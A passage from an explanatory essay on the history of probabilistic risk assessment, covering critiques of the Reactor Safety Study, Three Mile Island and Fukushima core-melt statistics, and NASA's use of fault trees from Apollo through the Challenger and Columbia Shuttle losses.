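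This gives a 63% chance that they would have failed within 5.5 hours. In fact they failed because their shared supply of compressed air ran out. Lewis and colleagues said that by the same reasoning a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next. They declined to say whether 1 in 300 was too high or too low. They also rejected the study's conclusion, based on this analysis, that fires added little to the risk.

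The reviewers were equally unconvinced about earthquakes. The team had assumed that an earthquake would melt the core only if at least two safety systems failed, and had used the square-root model to estimate the chance of that. It had also forgotten to allow for the number of possible pairs, which is 45 for ten systems. Hsieh and Okrent, at the University of California, Los Angeles, had allowed for design and construction errors and found that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk. The reviewers wanted a more thorough investigation before they would accept either answer.

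### Two reactors and early deaths

The study extended its results from two reactors to 100 without adding any uncertainty for differences in design. For example, Peach Bottom, one of the two, had a device that automatically stopped certain pumps if the control rods failed to go in, which made a core melt after such a failure ten times less likely. Many other reactors did not have this device in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978. By the study's figures, a plant without the device but otherwise identical to Peach Bottom would have about 10⁻⁴ core melts per reactor-year from control rod failures alone, over three times Peach Bottom's total from all causes.

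The executive summary's comparisons with other disasters left out deaths from cancer. Reviewers of the draft had asked the team to label the graphs "early fatalities" instead of "fatalities", but it had not. Lewis and colleagues called this an "egregious" failure to respond. They also credited the study as the first to calculate cancers, genetic defects and land contamination systematically.

The estimates of deaths were uncertain too. The estimate of early deaths assumed that everyone with a dangerous dose would get careful hospital treatment, which nobody had properly planned for. With minimal treatment, about three times as many would die. The number of cancers depended on whether radiation adds a fixed number of cases or multiplies the existing rate, which rises with age. If it multiplies the rate for life, there would be about four times as many cancers as the study estimated.

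### The Union of Concerned Scientists and the industry

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of reactor safety, published its own review of the study in August 1977. One of its main complaints was about quality assurance, the checks that a plant's builders have followed the design. A member of Rasmussen's team had written memos describing two ways to cover the subject. The team could collect only evidence that the checks worked, or it could start from the defects that government inspectors had found. The memos' author preferred the second approach, but the final report left out a whole section on quality assurance. Daniel Ford, the Union's executive director, told Lewis's panel that the team had deliberately avoided information that might cast doubt on reactor safety.

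The team replied that the section was not relevant to the task its members had written it for. The memo writer told the panel that the inspectors' findings should give the public confidence, but that opponents of nuclear power could have misused them, and that leaving them out was right. Lewis and colleagues rejected the charge of dishonesty because the team had turned down Approach A, though they strongly disapproved of the team considering it at all. Von Hippel dissociated himself from this part of the report. Whatever the motive, the omission mattered because a fault tree describes the plant as designed, and at Browns Ferry the cables did not follow the design rules.

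The electricity industry's research institute published a contractor's defence of the study's numbers. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* accepted most of the panel's criticisms but rejected its claim that nobody could tell whether the results were too high or too low. It argued that they were at most a factor of 4 too low, and that the mean was most likely 12 times too high. It agreed with the panel that the study had understated its uncertainty, finding the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13.

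### The withdrawal and Three Mile Island

Early in 1979 Lewis told the NRC's commissioners that the uncertainties were so large that he could learn nothing useful from the study about the safety of civilian reactors. In January the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. It added that the review of the draft had been inadequate and that nobody should use the absolute values of the risks uncritically. The *New York Times* reported that the agency had revoked its support for the study, although the Commission still said the work offered important insights. *The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock's 2011 blog post for the NRC, quotes Tom Murley, a senior official, who recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

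Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps that supplied water to its steam generators stopped, and the backup pumps could not deliver any because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened, as it should, but stuck open. The control panel indicated the valve had closed. Misled by their instruments, the operators turned off pumps the reactor needed while cooling water escaped through the valve. Little radiation reached the public.

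The accident at Three Mile Island was a small loss-of-coolant accident made worse by human error, and the Reactor Safety Study had ranked both among the main causes of core melts. The study had also predicted that the containment would hold back most of the radioactivity in most core melts, but it had not predicted this sequence of events. Bartel notes that its analysis of Surry did not include operators misreading an instrument and switching off the pumps they needed. The reactor at Three Mile Island also had a different manufacturer and different steam generators from those at Surry, so an exact match was unlikely.

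Lewis's panel had also been partly right. Six months before the accident, the panel complained that the NRC's research and rules paid too little attention to small leaks, transients and human error, despite the study's findings. It also warned that the event trees might have missed some serious human errors. But it thought the study had probably underrated operators' ability to rescue a plant, as they had at Browns Ferry.

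### From Three Mile Island to routine use

A presidential commission and an NRC inquiry into the accident both recommended wider use of PRA, which they saw as the best available guide to how serious accidents could happen and what might prevent them. By 1983 analysts had completed at least 18 more PRAs. The General Accounting Office's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1985), a report for Congress, found that these had led to safety improvements that plants would not otherwise have made. One company discovered that the failure of either of two relays would disable an emergency power system, the same kind of weakness as relay K2 in the pressure tank, and quickly corrected the fault.

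The office warned the NRC not to use overall risk estimates as the sole or primary basis for its decisions, and the NRC agreed. Research could reduce some of the uncertainty, but analysts would still have little experience of severe accidents and could not be sure that they had found every important sequence. A full PRA of one plant could also take two years and cost several million dollars.

The method nevertheless became routine. In 1988 the NRC issued a rule on "station blackout", the loss of all alternating-current power, which the Reactor Safety Study had identified as an important danger 13 years earlier. In 1990 it published NUREG-1150, which assessed five plants with 15 years of new data. The results were similar to the earlier study's, but the estimated risks were lower. The NRC also asked plant owners to look for weaknesses in their reactors. *A Review of NRC Staff Uses of Probabilistic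 Risk Assessment* (1994), by a working group of NRC staff, reported that essentially all of the owners were carrying out PRAs by 1994. The NRC had set up the group after its safety advisers complained in 1991 that the staff used PRA inconsistently.

In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC committed to using PRA more in "all regulatory matters", as far as the methods and data allowed. PRA was to complement rather than replace the older approach, in which regulators specify accidents that a plant must withstand and require several layers of protection. Regulatory Guide 1.174, issued in 1998, explains how plant owners can use a PRA to support a request to change the terms on which the NRC licensed their plant. A 2004 guide covers how to judge whether a PRA is good enough for such purposes. The NRC calls regulation that uses PRA in this way "risk-informed".

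In 2012 an NRC report proposed that the agency formally adopt a framework based on managing risk, but the agency had not acted on the proposal by 2016. Bartel wrote that year that many regulations still set fixed requirements, and that the NRC would have to keep them while it gradually developed others.

### The record of core melts

If the study's estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ core melts per reactor-year was right, the chance of a core melt in the 659 reactor-years that the NRC's staff had counted shortly before Three Mile Island was only about 3%. The accident therefore suggests that the estimate was too low, but one accident is weak evidence. Even if the true rate had been ten times higher, there would have been only a 28% chance of a core melt by then.

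The next core melts in reactors of these types came in March 2011 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck while three of the plant's reactors were running. Emergency power was available to cool them until the tsunami knocked it out, and all three cores melted. Loss of power was already a familiar danger, but this time one tsunami caused it at several reactors at once.

By 2011 the world's light-water reactors, which include both types in the study, had run for roughly 10,000 reactor-years. The study's rate implies about 0.5 core melts in that time. There were two, counting Fukushima as one accident, which gives a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or four times the estimate. But with only two events, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 7 × 10⁻⁴, which includes the study's figure. The count excludes the 1986 accident at Chernobyl,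 which involved a very different kind of reactor. The figures also combine plants of many designs and ages in many countries, whereas the study dealt with American reactors of the 1970s.

The record is stronger evidence against the industry contractor's claim that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high. If the study's core melt estimate were too high by that factor, the chance of two accidents in 10,000 reactor-years would have been around 1 in 1,000.

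The probability depends heavily on how one counts Fukushima. If it counts as one accident, the total is two, and the chance of two or more accidents in 10,000 reactor-years is about 1 in 11, assuming the study's rate was right. If each melted core counts as a separate, independent accident, the total is four, and the chance of four or more is only about 1 in 570. But the three reactors at Fukushima did not fail independently, so treating them as if they did is the same mistake as multiplying the failure probabilities of two pumps in a room that can flood.

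## How NASA gave up quantified fault trees and took them up again

Early in the Apollo programme, NASA tried to estimate its chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them home. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe the estimate only as a calculation "of some sort" that gave an unacceptably low chance of success. The result discouraged NASA from making numerical risk estimates until 1986, and the agency relied instead on FMEA and other methods that do not use probabilities.

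The story comes from second-hand accounts. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, gives the chance of success as "less than 5 percent" and writes that NASA's head feared the numbers "could do irreparable harm". Jones, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, took both details from a 1989 magazine article by Bell and Esch. Jones also quotes a forecast that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely, which means about 1 in 11 three-person crews would return. None of these accounts reproduces the calculation or shows that it used a fault tree.

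Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain why the answer was so low. The analysts allowed for uncertainty by entering a cautious failure rate for each subsystem instead of an average one, and the caution multiplied. Suppose a mission needs 100 parts to work, and each has a 3 in 1,000 chance of failing:

0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

If the analyst raises each failure chance tenfold to be on the safe side, the chance of success falls from 74% to 5%:

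0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Apollo crews landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts, and NASA lost nobody in space. If each mission had a 5% chance of success, the odds of doing that well were about 1 in 10 million. Either the 5% estimate was badly wrong or NASA greatly improved the design afterwards. But NASA did not replace the estimate with a better one. A few years later, according to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, people at NASA were casually quoting failure chances of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million per flight.

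### The critical items list

NASA used failure mode and effects analysis for the Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011. It rated a part Criticality 1 if its failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, Criticality 1R if such a part had a backup, and Criticality 2 if its failure could end the mission. NASA's policy was not to fly with critical items, so each one needed a waiver and a written justification for keeping it.

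These categories describe how bad a failure would be, but not how likely it is. A single part that fails once in a million flights is less dangerous than a pair of parts that each fail once in 100 flights, because the pair will fail together once in 10,000 flights even if their failures are independent. Later studies found that parts outside Criticality 1 could account for as much as 30% of the Shuttle's risk.

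The justifications could also be one-sided. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) examined NASA's December 1982 justification for the Shuttle's solid-fuel rocket motors. The justification cited 18 motors that had worked and 1,076 successful tests of joints on the Titan III rocket. It left out the differences between the two designs, a failure in a burst test, and the hot-gas erosion that engineers had seen on the second Shuttle flight in the rubber O-rings that sealed the motor joints. NASA did not update the document as more O-ring problems appeared.

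The 18 successes were also weak evidence that the motors were reliable. Even if one motor in ten failed, there would be a 15% chance of 18 successes in a row.

### Challenger

On 28 January 1986, on the Shuttle's 25th flight, an O-ring failed in the right-hand booster. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

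Past launches did not support the managers' figure. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but considered 1 in 1,000 unattainable. Each Shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure. NASA officials replied that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

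The estimates for the Shuttle's main engines differed just as much. Managers again gave 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman started from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, so

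500 / 250,000 = 1 in 500 per engine per mission

This left out problems that engineers knew about but had not solved. The estimate is rough, but anyone can check it against the record.

Feynman also objected to how managers had interpreted the O-ring damage. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only if it was cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". But the designers had not expected any erosion. Nobody understood why it varied from flight to flight, so nobody could be confident that it would not be three times as deep on the next one.

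NASA had some numerical studies of the Shuttle before the accident, but they offered little protection because the sponsor could choose the inputs. According to Jones, one study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed in about 1 in 40 launches, but NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force noted an "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction".

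### The Shuttle risk assessments

The National Research Council's committee recommended that NASA apply PRA to the Shuttle "at the earliest possible date". It wanted NASA to rank critical items by how likely they were to fail and to cause the worst outcome, because managers who gave all of them equal attention would have less time for the most dangerous. The list of critical items had grown from 2,369 to 4,686 as NASA reviewed the whole vehicle after the accident. The committee also wanted NASA to analyse the Shuttle as a single system and employ more staff trained in statistics, but it warned NASA not to put numerical analysis above sound technical judgement.

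Many at NASA still resisted. Some thought that a full PRA would cost too much and that the money would be better spent on strengthening the vehicle. Others distrusted Bayesian probability, which combines prior judgement with data, as too subjective. Two trial studies in 1987 and 1988 found important accident sequences that NASA's earlier analyses had missed. One concerned the auxiliary power units, which burned hydrazine, a flammable fuel. Adding a unit provided another backup but also another possible source of leaks and fire, so it could make the Shuttle less safe. Analysts could not compare these two effects using a list of critical parts.

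NASA also had to fund a study before it could launch the Galileo space probe, which carried plutonium. The first attempt at a PRA of a whole mission followed in 1995, using event trees and fault trees as the nuclear regulator did. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, list most of the estimates. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, give the details of the last two in this table:

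| Year | Method | Estimated chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Mainly engineering judgement (J. H. Wiggins Co.) | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | More use of failure data (Weatherwax) | 1 in 35 |
| 1989 | Galileo study, ascent only | 1 in 78 |
| 1995 | First PRA of all mission phases | 1 in 131 (range 1 in 76 to 1 in 230) |
| 1998 | Similar, but without integrating the Shuttle's elements | 1 in 234 |
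| 2006 | Full-scope PRA | 1 in 67 (range 1 in 45 to 1 in 100) |
| 2009 | The same PRA, revised | 1 in 85 (range 1 in 59 to 1 in 123) |

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. Hamlin and colleagues wrote in 2009 that their estimate "highly agrees" with the flight history, but two accidents are too few to test the estimate well. They are statistically compatible with any constant rate between about 1 in 19 and 1 in 560, a range that includes every estimate in the table except the first. The analysts who made the later estimates also knew about both accidents.

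The second accident came on 1 February 2003. Insulating foam had come off *Columbia*'s external fuel tank during launch and punctured the front edge of a wing. Hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry and destroyed the vehicle. The New York Times (2005) reported that NASA's rough estimate of the risk was now 1 in 100, more than twice what it had quoted before the accident. A spokesman attributed the increase to better understanding. Part of it may have been real, because Benjamin and colleagues report that foam strikes became much more common in the late 1990s, after NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam.

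A PRA that NASA commissioned in the early 1990s had already drawn attention to foam. It examined the tiles that protected the Shuttle's underside from heat, and estimated that they accounted for about 10% of the risk of losing a Shuttle and that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of that risk. Debris from the tank's foam insulation was one of the causes. The finding allowed inspectors to concentrate on the most dangerous tiles. But different NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles, and Paté-Cornell and Dillon saw this as a safety problem two years before *Columbia* was lost. The study had identified the kind of accident that destroyed *Columbia*, although it did not cover the panel that failed.

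NASA began building its own Shuttle PRA in 1996. An expert panel that included Paté-Cornell reviewed it in 2000 and found serious gaps. The software could not yet build fault trees or deal properly with common-cause failure, and the analysts assumed that astronauts made almost no mistakes. They left out parts in the lower criticality classes, which made the risk look too low, but also assumed that every failure they included would be disastrous, which made it look too high. Nobody could tell which error was larger. The Lewis report had reached the same conclusion about the Reactor Safety Study 22 years earlier.

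The 2009 version was much more thorough, with contributions from almost 200 people. Strikes by tiny meteoroids and orbital debris were the largest source of risk, at 31% of the total, followed by main engine failures at 13% and launch debris at 10%. Launch debris had ranked first in 2006, but NASA had since reduced foam loss and introduced inspection and repair in orbit, which together cut the estimated risk from launch debris by 70%.

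### Looking back at the first flights

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the model and 30 years of experience to calculate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper report of NASA's results, which put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011. Benjamin and colleagues give 1 in 12 for the first flight. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The large improvements came only after the accidents.

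These figures may be somewhat too high. They imply an average of 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, but there was only one. Even if the figures are right, the chance of at most one loss was about 1 in 4, so NASA may have been lucky. Weatherwax had estimated a risk of 1 in 35 in 1983, within a factor of four of the later figure, although the Shuttle's programme manager said that "there was no way to know at the time" how high the risk was.

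Benjamin and colleagues then estimated what a detailed PRA would have found just before *Challenger* by removing from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. They estimated that the true risk was about five times what such a PRA would have shown. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the PRA would have given about 1 in 50, still 2,000 times the managers' figure. The factor of five is uncertain because it depends on guessing how analysts in 1986 would have rated the O-rings and the foam.

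### What the 2002 handbook added

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* introduced readers to the binary decision diagram, which gives the probability of the top event without first finding the minimal cut sets. The computer takes one basic event at a time and splits the problem into two cases, one in which the event occurs and one in which it does not. For the water supply with one valve (C) and two parallel pumps (A and B), it gives

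P(T) = P(C) + (1 − P(C)) · P(A) · P(B)

If each failure has a probability of 0.1, the answer is exactly 0.109, whereas the rare event approximation gives 0.110.

Spacecraft also need different equipment in different phases of a mission, and damage in one phase may have no effect until a later one. In the 2006 Shuttle PRA, 86% of the estimated risk began during launch or in orbit, but two-thirds of the losses would happen during the return to Earth. An analysis that treated the mission as a single period would hide this delay. After *Columbia*, NASA used the delay by giving crews the means to find and repair damage before they came home.

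An ordinary fault tree also ignores the order of failures, which can matter. Suppose a switch brings in a backup when the main unit fails. If the switch breaks first, the backup is useless, but if it breaks after the changeover, the backup keeps running. An AND gate counts both cases as system failures. Dynamic fault trees have special gates for such sequences, and analysts can solve these trees with a Markov model, which lists the system's possible states and the rates at which it moves between them.

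Stamatelatos and colleagues use a hypothetical computer as one of their examples, and a simple computer shows how the method works. It has two running processors, 1 and 2, and a "cold" spare, 3, which is switched off and cannot fail until it replaces one of them. The computer needs only one working processor, so this part has six working states:

- Processors 1 and 2 are running, with 3 in reserve.
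- Processor 1 has failed, and 2 and 3 are running.
- Processor 2 has failed, and 1 and 3 are running.
- Only one processor is left, which may be 1, 2 or 3.

If each running processor fails at a rate λ, the first failure comes at a rate of 2λ, the second also at 2λ because the spare has taken over, and the third at λ. Over a short time t, the chance of losing all three is

P ≈ (2λ · 2λ · λ) · t³/6 = ⅔ (λt)³

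An ordinary AND gate would give (λt)³, half as much again, because it assumes that the spare was running from the start.

The computer also has four memory units, of which it needs three. The memory therefore has five working states, one with all four units working and four with a single unit failed. The processors have six working states, so a Markov model of the whole computer needs 6 × 5 = 30, and each further part multiplies the number again. But if the processors and the memory fail independently, the analyst can solve them separately, using a Markov model for the processors and an ordinary fault tree for the memory. An OR gate then combines the two answers. This method doesn't work if the two parts share something, such as a power supply.

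The handbook was part of a wider effort to train NASA's own staff in PRA instead of leaving the analysis to contractors. NASA (2004) then set agency-wide procedural requirements for PRA, including when programmes should use it and who was responsible for carrying it out.

### Abandoned analysis, organisations and software

Jones (2018), in *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, calls the decision to abandon risk analysis the "ultimate cause" of both Shuttle losses. Jones argues that NASA designed the Shuttle without knowing how dangerous it was. The crew sat beside the rockets instead of above them, had no means of escape during launch, and depended on fragile tiles. An analysis at the design stage might have shown how much these choices increased the danger.

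The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead blamed the way NASA worked. Engineers and managers saw O-ring damage on flight after flight and came to accept it, while following the agency's own rules. She called this the "normalization of deviance". The board that investigated *Columbia* found much the same pattern in NASA's response to falling foam.

Vaughan's explanation fits the record of the two accidents better than Jones's. NASA had risk estimates before *Challenger* and overrode the worrying ones, and it had a PRA that identified foam as a danger a decade before *Columbia*. In both cases people knew of the danger but underestimated it. Jones's argument is stronger on the Shuttle's design, although political pressure to promise a cheap and useful vehicle might have led NASA to ignore a better analysis too.

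Nancy Leveson, a software and systems safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues more fundamentally that accidents can result from interactions between components that all work as designed, and that a method based on chains of failures will miss them. Software is the clearest case, because it does not wear out or break. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999, most likely because its software registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines too early. The sensors and the software had worked as their designers specified. Leveson would instead analyse the whole system of controls, including managers, budgets and schedules.

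PRA practitioners concede much of this. Benjamin and colleagues, one of whom worked in NASA's safety office, write that PRA is good at finding combinations of component failures but "typically ineffective" at finding accidents that arise from complex interactions. An analyst can add "software shuts off the engines too early" to a fault tree only after thinking of it, and even then has little basis for giving it a probability.

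One study proposes keeping probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) and adding a safety margin for the risks it misses. Across 19 families of launch vehicle worldwide, the study found that about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% over the long run. It attributes most of this early excess risk to dangers that designers did not know about or underestimated. If a PRA puts the chance of losing a new spacecraft's crew at 1 in 200, and the true risk is five times higher, the chance is actually 1 in 40. The margin has to be estimated from the history of other vehicles, so it depends on a judgement about how closely the new one resembles them.

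In 2014, NASA's safety advisory panel asked for such a margin for the Space Launch System and Orion, the rocket and crew capsule that NASA later chose for its Artemis missions to the Moon. The panel warned that the actual risk, especially on early flights, could be significantly higher than the calculated risk.
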